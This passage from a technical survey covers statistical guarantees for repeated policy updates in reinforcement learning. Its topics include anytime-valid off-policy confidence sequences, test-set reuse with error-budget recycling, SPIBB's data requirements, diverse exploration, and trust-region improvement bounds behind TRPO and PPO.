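The proof by Karampatziakis and colleagues assumes that one fixed policy collects all the data. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) remove this assumption in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. They divide by the probability of the chosen action under the policy in use when each visitor arrived, and that policy can depend on all earlier data. The betting argument still works because it depends only on the mean of each weighted reward given the past, which is J(π_c) by the calculation above.

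They also do not need to know the largest possible weight. In one of their examples, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. A bound that depends on the largest weight would use 1,000, even though almost all weights are 5 or less. Their interval depends on how much the weighted rewards actually vary. A model that predicts rewards can narrow the interval further, and the interval remains valid even if the model is poor. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) builds on this framework to study how to collect one stream of data for answering several such questions.

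The operator may check the interval after every visitor, stop or continue for any reason, and change the behaviour policy in response. If they revise the candidate in response to the data, however, they cannot keep its accumulated wealth, because the revised candidate is a new policy. Its gamblers have to start again with visitors who arrive after the revision.

An operator who lists the candidate policies at the start can test them all on the same data. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, gives each of m listed policies a confidence sequence with error level δ/m and drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this never removes the best policy. If a single policy is best and the weighted rewards do not keep getting more variable, the number of observations needed to identify it grows only with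 log m, but with the inverse square of its lead over the runner-up. For example, a shop that lists five candidates could deploy the first one that beats the incumbent, let it collect data, and continue testing the other four without starting again. If the shop used these data to design a sixth candidate, it would need data from new visitors to test it.

All of these results concern contextual bandits, where the policy makes one decision per visitor and its actions do not change who comes next or how they respond. Waudby-Smith and colleagues let conditions vary over time, but not in response to earlier actions. They also rule out algorithms that always take the action that currently looks best, because the weights of the other actions would then be infinite. If visitors return but do not influence each other, the shop could treat each visitor's whole trajectory as one observation, and the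 betting argument would still hold. But the weights again multiply over visits, so long trajectories can make the interval too wide to use.

### Using each observation first as a test and then for training

A learner that improves after every observation never has a finished candidate policy to hold back for testing. Whitehouse and colleagues study what an operator can still estimate in this case. Their method trains a policy on all data so far, scores it on the next observation, adds that observation to the training data and repeats. Because the method uses each observation for scoring before training, each policy is fixed before the observation that scores it.

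The average score estimates the average return of these successive policies. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the policies approach the best one in their class so quickly that their remaining shortfall is small compared with the statistical error. Subtracting the baseline's return from the average score therefore gives an interval for how much the best policy would improve on the baseline. The interval is valid in the limit of large samples, even if the probability of trying an action shrinks almost as fast as 1/t.

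They also describe when an operator can safely train and test on the same full dataset. The resulting intervals are still valid in large samples if observations are independent, the policy class is not too complex and exactly one policy is best. This guarantee no longer holds when several policies are equally good, which is common in practice, for example when some patients respond equally to treatment and placebo.

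Whitehouse and colleagues applied their method to an experiment on job assistance in Jordan. Their estimates were generally more cautious than those of the original analysis, which had assumed a single best policy, but they confirmed that choosing the form of help for each person benefited Syrian refugees. An operator can use this kind of estimate to judge whether learning a new policy is worth the effort. The estimate does not certify the last policy the learner produced, which still needs a test on data that arrived after its training.

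### Reusing one test set many times

When labelled data are scarce, as in medicine, an operator may have only one test set for many updates. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit what the developer can learn from the test set by revealing only whether each modification passed.

This makes it possible to count the hypotheses. The developer's first model does not depend on the test data. The second can take two forms, one for a pass and one for a failure. The third can take four, and so on. Over T updates there are

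1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

possible tests, of which only T take place. For each possible history of passes and failures, the next model does not depend on the test data in any other way. An operator who limits the chance of any error across all 2^T − 1 possible tests has therefore also limited it for whichever sequence occurs.

The simplest correction divides δ equally among all the possibilities. With ten updates and δ = 0.05, each test runs at level 0.05/1,023, or about 0.00005. The required sample size depends on the level only through its logarithm, so even a level this small need not be prohibitive. The table uses the earlier Hoeffding formula, with a 90% chance of approving a gain of 0.05, to compare reusing a single test set with collecting fresh data for each of T tests at level δ/T.

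| Updates | Possible tests | Level of each test, reused data | Observations, one reused set | Observations, fresh data for every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,400 | 117,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 25,300 | 252,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 39,900 | 539,000 |

One reused test set can replace forty fresh ones with about a thirteenth of the data. However, the operator has to collect all of it before the first test, and a hospital with a few hundred labelled cases cannot meet any of these figures. The saving also depends on keeping scores and individual errors secret from the developer. If the developer sees either, there are far more than two possible next models.

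The same count shows how much of the theoretical guarantee Daedalus2 loses. Even if old test data influenced later candidates only through passes and failures, the k-th test could involve any of 2^(k−1) candidates. The bound on its error probability would be 2^(k−1) · δ, which is 80% at the fifth test for δ = 0.05. The low error rates in the experiments suggest that real searches stay far from this worst case, but the proof cannot rule it out.

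### Recovering the lost power

An equal division puts most of the error budget on histories unlikely to occur. Feng and colleagues let the developer assign larger shares to the likely ones before testing starts. They also recycle the error level of each successful test, as Online Fallback does. In their experiments, 80% of that level goes to the next test. If that test fails, 80% of the remainder goes to the one after it, and so on. A pass at a level of 0.05 thus adds 0.04 to the level of the next test, 0.008 to the following one if that test fails, and 0.0016 to the one after that if both fail. A developer who was certain that every modification would pass could run every test at the full 0.05, but would have no error budget left after a single failure.

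Correlation between models also allows higher significance thresholds. Successive versions of a model usually make similar predictions, so a test set that overestimates the performance of one tends to overestimate that of the next. Instead of relying on the union bound, Feng and colleagues calculate the probability that a bad modification passes after the preceding ones have failed, and raise its threshold until this probability equals the assigned level. If two models are nearly identical and the first has failed, the second is unlikely to pass by chance, so its threshold can be higher.

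Their last method requires the developer to write down in advance an exact plan for future updates, such as refitting the same model every month. The planned models serve only as reference points. They never go into use, and nobody learns how they score. The closer the actual updates stay to the plan, the smaller the correction. If the developer followed the plan exactly, the correction would need to cover a number of tests proportional to T, rather than 2^T − 1.

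In the first simulation, the developer tried to exploit the test set. The starting model was already the best possible, so any approval was an error. The developer kept changing the coefficients of irrelevant variables and continued in whichever direction had passed. Testing 50 modifications on the same 100 observations, each at the 10% significance level without correction, led to at least one wrong approval in 75% of runs. Performance was measured by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the uncorrected tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The developer saw only passes and failures, so limiting the feedback is not enough without stricter significance levels. All the corrected methods kept the error rate within 10%.

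The second simulation had a well-meaning developer who refitted a model as new data arrived, with 800 test observations and up to 15 tests.

| Method | Modifications approved on average |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling and correlation between successive models | 5 |
| Recycling and correlation with a written plan | 5.5 |

Most of the improvement came from recycling. The final AUC was 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with equal division. Feng and colleagues found the same ranking with intensive-care records, using a model that predicted dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead and a test set of 500 admissions. The differences were smaller there because most of the model's gains came early. Recycling suits a developer whose modifications usually pass. After a long run of failures, there is little left to recycle, and the test levels become very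 small again.

These experiments concern models that only make predictions. For a policy, the reusable test set is a log of what earlier policies did, and it becomes less useful as candidates differ more from those policies. In the log of the shop's baseline, three free-delivery visits in a row have a weight of 43 for the first candidate. For a later candidate that offers free delivery with probability 0.95, the weight is 107. Correcting the error levels makes reusing such a log valid, but the log still contains few trajectories like those the new candidate would produce.

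## What the data-generating policy makes provable

The action probabilities of the behaviour policy limit what anyone can prove from its log. A shop that has never offered free delivery cannot certify a policy that does, however many records it has of customers who were offered a discount. It needs either new data or an assumption from outside the log, such as that free delivery sells about as well as a voucher of the same value.

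### How precision falls as policies diverge

Coverage is a matter of degree. Suppose that in every state the behaviour policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate takes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If a trajectory contains only the candidate's preferred actions, its importance weight grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, reaching about 6 after 10 steps and about 9,100 after 50. The lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin proportional to this largest weight from the estimated return. The table assumes returns between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence.

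| Steps | Largest weight | Margin with 8,000 trajectories | Trajectories for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.016 | 860 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.085 | 23,000 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 125 | 50 billion |

Bounds that use the variance are much tighter here, because the maximum weight of 9,100 almost never occurs. The mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04 for one step and 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 7.1 for fifty. As a rough guide, 8,000 trajectories from the behaviour policy give about as much information as 1,100 from the candidate.

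But the growth is still exponential, and much faster when the policies differ more. For the shop's first candidate, which offers free delivery with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, the mean squared weight is 2.56 per visit and about 12,000 over ten visits. By the same rough guide, 8,000 ten-visit trajectories are worth less than one trajectory collected under the candidate itself.

### Changing the policy only where data are plentiful

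*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, a method that estimates how the environment responds to each action instead of multiplying importance weights. SPIBB changes the policy only where it has enough data.

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
2. Build a model of the environment from the observed frequencies of next states and the average rewards.
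3. If an action's count in a state is below a threshold N, copy the baseline's probability for that action.
4. Give the rest of the probability in that state to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

For example, suppose the baseline takes actions a, b and c with probabilities 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38, and the log contains 1,000 visits to the state. The counts are then about 600, 20 and 380. If the threshold is 50, b's count is below it, so b keeps its probability of 0.02. If a looks better than c, the new policy takes a with probability 0.98 and never takes c.

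The theorem uses discounted returns, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value, for some γ below 1. Let V be the largest possible size of a return, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and G the new policy's estimated gain over the baseline in the model. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_new) ≥ J(π_b) + G − [4V / (1 − γ)] · √((2/N) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)).

The last term is a penalty for errors in the model. The theorem's approximation error, ζ, is this penalty minus G, so the guarantee allows the new policy to be worse than the baseline by up to ζ. G cannot be negative, because the baseline satisfies the copying rule.

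An earlier theorem by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow required enough data on every action in every state. SPIBB requires it only where the policy changes, so the guarantee can still hold when some actions are rare in the data. If V stays fixed, the penalty grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. Laroche and colleagues contrast this with importance weighting, whose data requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps.

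The SPIBB experiments used a grid of 25 squares where moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, a standard method that relies on its estimated model everywhere beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were far below the baseline, sometimes even with large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice, and the standard method built policies on those few lucky results. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions when both the threshold and the dataset were very small.

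A version for neural networks replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. In a simulated helicopter task with 300 runs per setting, policies trained with a threshold of 8 or more outperformed the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs.

### How much data the theorem needs

The thresholds in these experiments are far too low for the theorem to guarantee anything. On the 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.1, a threshold of 50 gives a penalty of about 80, but no two returns can differ by more than 2. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require a threshold of 32 million.

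Much of this requirement comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for every action leading to every state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by breaking each transition into a chain of yes-or-no steps. An action with four possible next states becomes "state 1 or not", then "state 2 or not", and so on, so each estimate concerns only two outcomes. The chain is used only in the proof and doesn't change the algorithm. The penalty then contains ln(8S²A²/δ) in place of ln(2SA · 2^S / δ), so the required threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The table applies both formulas to four actions and a penalty of 0.1, with the other values as before.

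| States | Threshold, 2019 theorem | Threshold, 2023 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

A second bound in the same paper, based on the exact distribution of yes-or-no outcomes, is even tighter. But Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that 100 states still require more than 10 million samples of each action in each state, which they call infeasible. In their experiments, they took thresholds of the usual size, calculated the ζ each implied, and ran SPIBB with the lower thresholds that the new bounds allow for the same ζ. On the grid, SPIBB with the tighter bound started improving on the baseline with about half the data.

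*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data requirement by pooling samples. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. An operator who knows this, but not the probability itself, can pool the samples from all the squares. Pooling reduced the data requirement by more than two orders of magnitude on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent.

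They also remove some actions without any data. An optimal policy never takes an action whose highest possible total reward is below the total the agent can guarantee from that state. In two other test environments, this pruning also saved about two orders of magnitude.

Pooling lets one unlucky estimate affect many states. In three environments, some of the 1,024 runs performed worse than the behaviour policy, and the losses were larger than under ordinary SPIBB. A higher threshold reduced these losses. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses were within ζ, but this gives little reassurance because ζ was about 2,895 in a taxi simulation.

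Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tested the bounds of several provably safe methods and likewise concluded that they need "huge amounts of data" to be useful. They also found an error in the safety proof of Soft-SPIBB, a 2019 variant that lets the policy change a little where data are scarce and more where they are plentiful. The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next. But if an action leads to n different states with equal probability, each state gets only about 1/n of the visits, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. With two such states, the assumption fails for any discount factor γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns that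 followed those actions in the log.

In practice, operators tune the SPIBB threshold for good results. An operator who needs a guarantee can use SPIBB to find a candidate policy and then test its safety on fresh data. But if that test uses importance weights, the exponential growth returns for long trajectories.

### Data from several policies or an unknown one

The environment's response to an action does not depend on which policy chose it, so SPIBB can add up counts from several behaviour policies. Its theory assumes that the baseline collected the data, and in practice this ensures that the log covers the situations the baseline usually meets. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB without this assumption by collecting grid data with a policy that moved at random, while SPIBB still copied from the original baseline. SPIBB still outperformed the other methods, but it was not completely safe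 with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities to copy them. A hospital that wants to improve on its doctors' decisions has records of their treatments but not the probabilities with which they chose them. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB's worst results deteriorated when they replaced the true behaviour policy with an estimate.

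Their own algorithm, DPRL, recommends an action only if the log contains it at least N times in that state and it led to returns at least as high as the state's average. Otherwise it defers to the doctor, so it never has to imitate the doctor's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the behaviour policy is at most

[V / (1 − γ)] · √((1/N) · ln(C/δ)),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N samples. The bound therefore depends on how much of the environment the log covers well, and the total number of states drops out. With C = 20 and the earlier values of V, γ and δ, limiting the loss to 0.1 takes about 212,000 samples per pair. This is far fewer than SPIBB needs, but few hospitals have so many records of one treatment in one situation.

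Sharma and colleagues also tried a version for continuous measurements on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With a threshold of 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method with a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, though the estimate came from the records, not a trial. The list of changes was short enough for a doctor to review.

### When a safe update removes the evidence for the next

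Suppose an operator runs SPIBB repeatedly in the state with actions a, b and c. Each batch contains 1,000 visits, the threshold is 50, and the behaviour policy takes b 2% of the time. After the first batch, b has only 20 samples, so the new policy keeps taking b 2% of the time. The second batch raises the total to 40 and the third to 60. That exceeds the threshold, so SPIBB can then use b more often or drop it.

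Laroche and colleagues also propose a variant that can lower but not raise the probability of an uncertain action. If b looks poor in its first 20 samples, the variant sets its probability to zero. Later batches then contain no samples of b, so its count stays at 20. If each round also treats the incumbent as the new baseline, b can never return, because its probability may not exceed the incumbent's, which is now zero.

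Suppose b leads to a purchase 10% of the time, and the alternatives 5%. There is a 12% chance that b's first 20 samples include no purchase, in which case the variant permanently discards the best action. Under the copying rule, the operator judges b after 60 samples, and the chance that its observed purchase rate is then below 5% is about 5%. Waiting for those samples loses few purchases. Even if b never led to a purchase, taking it 2% of the time would lose the shop one purchase per 1,000 visits.

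In experiments with a single batch, the variant was safer than the copying rule and usually had higher returns, although it lacks a proof. Dropping an action that looks bad is often right, and a single-batch experiment doesn't measure the value of what the operator might learn later. Laroche and colleagues suggest that repeated batches may be an exception.

An update can therefore be safe and still prevent the operator from collecting the data needed for the next one. The copying rule reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the example, SPIBB stops taking c after the first batch because a looked better. If c's 380 samples happened to understate its value, no later data will correct the estimate. The operator also stops learning about any state that the system reaches only through c.

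Repetition also weakens the theorem, whose proof covers one batch from a fixed policy. Once early results influence how often the policy tries an action, the plain averages in the model can have the bias described earlier, and the operator needs bounds that remain valid under adaptive collection. If every round copies from the latest incumbent, the permitted loss ζ accumulates like a non-inferiority margin. Copying from the original baseline each time avoids this and also keeps b at 2% until b has enough samples.

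### Deploying several safe policies at once

Tests based on importance weights have a similar problem. Data from an improved policy help the operator test slightly better policies of the same kind, as in Daedalus2, but are poorly suited to testing a good policy that acts differently. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, argue that deploying a single policy therefore biases the next safety test towards candidates that resemble it.

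Their remedy is to deploy several different policies that have all passed the test. Suppose there are two actions and two equally good policies, A and B. A takes the first action with probability 0.8, and B takes it with probability 0.2. One of the next two candidates resembles A and takes the first action with probability 0.9, and the other resembles B and takes it with probability 0.1. The table gives the mean squared weight for each candidate. A value of 1 means the data are as informative as the candidate's own, and at higher values the test needs more data.

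| Data from | Candidate resembling A | Candidate resembling B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.06 | 4.06 |
| B only | 4.06 | 1.06 |
| A and B equally | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| A and B equally, weights divided by their average probability | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Cohen and colleagues weight each trajectory by the policy that produced it, as in the third row. They prove that an equal split gives the same average variance as choosing one of the policies at random, and that it is the safest choice when nobody knows the next candidates. With an equal split, no candidate depends on a lucky choice of behaviour policy. Dividing by the average probability under both policies, as COPTIMIST does, would also lower the average variance.

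Their algorithm collects a fixed number of trajectories each round, split equally among the approved policies, and divides the data into training and test sets as Daedalus does. It trains one candidate on all the training data and the others on random resamples of that data, so that the candidates differ. It then tests every candidate against a floor that rises as the deployed policies improve.

The main experiment used a small grid with 40 trajectories per round. Over 50 runs, the method reached an average return of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the same algorithm with one candidate per round. It confirmed an optimal policy in every run, after 16 rounds on average. The single-candidate version took 22 rounds on average and failed in five runs. The method's total returns over the learning period were 12% higher on the grid, 5% higher in mountain car and 3% higher in a task where a two-link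 robot arm swings up.

The rate of wrong approvals stayed well below 5% in all three tasks, but the guarantee covers only one round at a time, relies on the approximate t-test, and controls only the expected share of bad policies among those approved in that round. Like Daedalus2, the algorithm also keeps old test data that influenced later candidates. Diversity helps less when there are few different ways to act well, and Cohen and colleagues expect its advantage to shrink as policies approach the optimum.

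In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) train the policies to differ from the start. After each batch, they fit a simulator to all the data and use it to train ten policies. The training objective rewards good performance and a large distance between the two policies whose simulated trajectories are most alike. Rewarding the average distance instead would have let nine similar policies and one outlier score well. They train one of the ten without the distance term and use it to measure performance, but all ten collect data.

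The test used a simulator of industrial control problems, with hard limits that kept the machine's settings in a safe range. The table gives the average cost with standard errors. The initial data had a cost of 216.5.

| Round | Without diversity | With diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 |
| 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 190.6 ± 1.0 |
| 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 186.5 ± 1.5 |
| 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 |

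Diversity made no difference in the first round but helped from the second round on, as one would expect if the benefit comes through better data. The evidence is weak, because the final difference of 6.2 is only about 1.3 times its standard error and the paper gives the number of repetitions as three in one place and six in another.

A second experiment replaced the hard limits with a penalty for actions unlikely under the policies that collected the data. The final costs were 194.0 with diversity and 196.8 without. Najib and colleagues note that this penalty weakens as the data become more varied. The permitted range thus follows the system's past behaviour, much as the Reset rule for medical software follows the latest approved model. The policy could therefore drift far from the original over many rounds. Neither version offers a statistical guarantee.

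### Making fewer deployments

An operator can also change the policy fewer times. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) calls an algorithm deployment-efficient if it learns a task with few different data-collecting policies. An algorithm that deploys I policies and collects B observations with each uses I × B samples, and it can be efficient in deployments but inefficient in samples, or the reverse. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method, updates its policy after every observation, which amounts to between 100,000 and a million deployments on standard tasks.

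Their algorithm, BREMEN, does much more training between deployments.

1. Collect a large batch of data with the current policy.
2. Fit several models of the environment to all the data so far.
3. Train a network to imitate the policy that collected the latest batch, and add a fixed amount of random variation to it.
4. Improve this imitation inside the models, in small steps that each stay close to the one before.
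5. Deploy the result and repeat.

On four simulated robots, BREMEN learned to move well from a random start with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 observations each. Under the same limit on deployments, the other methods often made little progress. BREMEN saved deployments but needed substantially more observations than soft actor-critic did without the limit.

BREMEN does not include a safety test, and Matsushima and colleagues say that an operator needs to validate each policy before deploying it. A guarantee for the whole sequence requires far fewer observations when there are fewer policies to validate. By the earlier formula for paired observations, 200 tests that share an error budget of 0.05 need more than 26 times as many observations in total as ten tests.

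Deploying fewer policies does not by itself preserve coverage, since a batch of 200,000 observations from a policy that never takes b still contains no samples of b. With fewer updates, each one also has to achieve more, which usually means a larger change of policy and larger importance weights in its safety test. An operator could combine the two approaches by running only a few rounds with several different policies in each, but every policy would still need its own safety test and share of the error budget.

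## Improvement bounds when each update uses fresh data from the current policy

The methods so far approve or reject a finished candidate, but an operator can also protect a sequence of updates by limiting how far each one moves the policy. In every round, the operator collects a new batch of data with the current policy, looks for a change that should raise the return, and moves the policy in that direction no further than a theorem allows. If the operator knows every quantity in the theorem exactly, no update can lower the expected return.

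### The performance difference lemma

For a policy π, let Q_π(s, a) be the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Let V_π(s) be the same quantity when π chooses the first action too. The advantage of the action is

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

Suppose a visitor in some state will make 4.0 purchases on average under the shop's current policy, with later purchases discounted. If the figure is 4.3 when the shop offers free delivery at this step and follows its current policy afterwards, free delivery has an advantage of 0.3 in that state. In every state, the average advantage of the actions, weighted by how often the current policy chooses them, is zero.

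Sham Kakade and John Langford used advantages in 2002 to compare two policies. Their performance difference lemma is

J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[A_π(s₀, a₀) + γ · A_π(s₁, a₁) + γ² · A_π(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E_π′ is the average over trajectories that the new policy π′ produces. The proof is short. On average, the advantage at step t equals the reward at that step plus γ · V_π(s_{t+1}) minus V_π(s_t). In the discounted sum, every state value except the first cancels. What remains is the total reward of π′ minus V_π(s₀), and these two terms average to J(π′) and J(π).

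If the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, the return cannot fall, however large the change. Policy iteration, the classic method for environments with known rules, meets this condition by switching to the best action in every state at once. When the values are estimated, some states will usually get worse. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the return then tends to rise quickly at first and oscillate afterwards. In one example with only four states, approximate values make the policy alternate forever between two suboptimal versions.

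The lemma is hard to use because it averages over states that the new policy visits, while the data come from the old one. Suppose a delivery robot takes the left corridor on 99% of its runs and the right one on 1%. It earns 0.5 on the left and 0.6 on the right, where it slows down at a blind corner to avoid a crash that would leave it with nothing. Its average return is therefore 0.501. A new policy always turns right and no longer slows down. Under the old policy, turning right has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.501 = 0.099, and failing to slow down has an advantage of −0.6. The old policy reaches the corner on only 1% of runs, so weighting by its visits gives an apparent gain of 0.099 − 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.093. The new policy reaches the corner and crashes on every run, so the actual change is 0.099 − 0.6 = −0.501.

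### A lower bound on the improvement

The operator can estimate the gain as weighted by the old policy's visits:

G(π′) = [1 / (1 − γ)] · Σ_s d_π(s) · Σ_a π′(a|s) · A_π(s, a),

where d_π(s) is the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in state s. For very small changes, G is almost equal to the true gain. To find out how small a change has to be, let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and let ξ be the largest difference between the advantages of two actions in the same state. No advantage can then exceed ξ in size. The bound takes three steps.

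1. In each state, the two policies agree on all but a share D of their choices. By step t, their trajectories have therefore separated with probability at most tD. Averaging over t with discounting, the total variation distance between the states they visit is at most γD / (1 − γ).
2. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. Moving a probability of at most D from some actions to others changes this average by at most Dξ, so the new policy's average advantage lies between −Dξ and Dξ.
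3. Using the wrong distribution of states therefore changes the overall average by at most 2Dξ · γD / (1 − γ). The factor 1 / (1 − γ) in G turns this into an error in the return.

The result is

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + G(π′) − [2ξγ / (1 − γ)²] · D².

The estimated gain grows in proportion to the step size, and the penalty grows with the square of the step size, so the lower bound on improvement is positive for any small enough step in a direction with positive estimated gain.

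Kakade and Langford proved a bound of this form for mixtures, where the new policy follows a target policy with a small probability at each step and the current policy otherwise. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeats such updates. Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any two stochastic policies. It defines ξ as the largest absolute advantage. Its penalty has a factor of 4 instead of 2 because two advantages can differ by as much as 2ξ.

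If the operator can compute the bound exactly, repeated updates need no error budget. Let M_k(π) be the lower bound on J(π) computed from the current policy π_k. For π_k itself, both the estimated gain and the distance are zero, so M_k(π_k) = J(π_k). If π_{k+1} is the policy with the highest lower bound, then

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ M_k(π_{k+1}) ≥ M_k(π_k) = J(π_k).

The same argument applies at each later update, so the return never decreases. These inequalities hold with certainty, so no error probabilities add up over a long run. The sequence satisfies promise (d), and therefore (c) and (e).

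### How small the steps must be

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. If ξ = 1, the penalty is 19,800 · D², which is about 2 at a distance of 0.01 and 198 at a distance of 0.1. At the larger distance, the penalty is almost twice the largest possible return, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The estimated gain cannot make up for this, because it is at most ξD / (1 − γ), or 100 · D in this example. The table compares the two.

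| Distance D | Largest possible estimated gain | Penalty | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.08 |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.12 | +0.13 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.495 | +0.005 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 198 | none |

The bound therefore never guarantees an improvement of more than about 0.13 per update. The guarantee is largest at a distance of 0.0025, which means changing an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5025. Guaranteeing a total improvement of 10 takes at least 80 updates. Setting ξ = 1 is a mild assumption, since one action can be worth up to 100 more than another.

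Conservative policy iteration assumes this worst case. Suppose a target policy has an average advantage of 0.1 per step, so the estimated gain from switching to it completely is 10. By the formulas that Metelli and colleagues report, conservative policy iteration would move about 0.00025% of the way to the target and guarantee an improvement of 0.000013.

Metelli and colleagues get larger steps by replacing worst-case values with actual ones. Their penalty uses the average distance between the policies over the states visited, and the actual range of the target's advantage across states. If the average total variation distance is 0.25 and the range is 1, the step in the same example moves the policy 0.2% of the way to the target, with a guaranteed improvement of 0.010. This improvement is 800 times as large as before, but still small on a scale of 100.

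In a test on a chain of 50 states, with exact values and γ = 0.9, the main algorithm reached the optimal policy in 44 updates. Two variants that choose a separate step size for each state, or for each state and action, took more than 100. Conservative policy iteration was much slower and only approaches the optimum in the limit. Ordinary policy iteration, which has no step limit, took one update. With exact values, limiting the step size only slows learning, so the bound is useful only if some of the values are wrong.

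### What a fixed limit or clipping gives up

Schulman and colleagues note that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the estimated gain within a trust region, a fixed limit on how far the policy may move. TRPO measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never smaller than the square of the total variation distance. It limits the average divergence over visited states because enforcing a limit in every state would be impractical.

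Each of these changes removes part of the proof. With a fixed limit, TRPO can accept a step whose penalty exceeds its estimated gain. For example, if the KL divergence can reach 0.01 in every state, the penalty in Schulman and colleagues' version is 396 for γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1. Averaging over states allows a large change in a rarely visited state, such as the robot's right corridor. TRPO also relies on estimates of the advantages. Schulman and colleagues report that it still tends to improve steadily on simulated walking robots and Atari games, but these observations do not guarantee improvement.

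Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method from 2017, replaces the trust region with clipping. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the action had a positive advantage, PPO stops rewarding increases in the ratio above a limit such as 1.2. If the advantage was negative, it stops rewarding decreases below a limit such as 0.8. Clipping removes the incentive to leave this range but does not prevent ratios from leaving it. Each adjustment to a neural network affects many states, so training on some actions can push the ratios of others outside the range.

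Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could be as large as 0.1, and at that distance the penalty in the example is 198. An operator who uses TRPO or PPO and wants a guarantee for each update must therefore test the new policy separately. The step limit makes that test easier because it keeps importance weights closer to 1, but the weights still multiply over long trajectories.

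### Choosing the amount of data

The operator has to estimate the advantage from real data, and the estimate may be wrong. In the approximate version of their algorithm, Metelli and colleagues subtract the largest likely error from this estimate before choosing the step.

1. Choose a target policy that seems better than the current one.
2. Run the current policy to estimate the target's average advantage, with enough trajectories that the error is at most e with probability 1 − δ.
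3. If the estimate is below e, stop.
4. Otherwise subtract e from the estimate, and take the step with the highest lower bound.

Each update then improves the return with probability at least 1 − δ. The second step, measuring the target's average advantage to within e, takes (16 / 9ε²) · ln(2/δ) trajectories, where ε = (1 − γ) · e, in addition to any data used to choose the target. In the earlier example, where the average advantage was 0.1, measuring it to within 0.05 at δ = 0.05 takes 26 million trajectories of about 1,000 steps each. If the target differs completely from the current policy in some state, the guaranteed increase in return from the update is only 0.000003.

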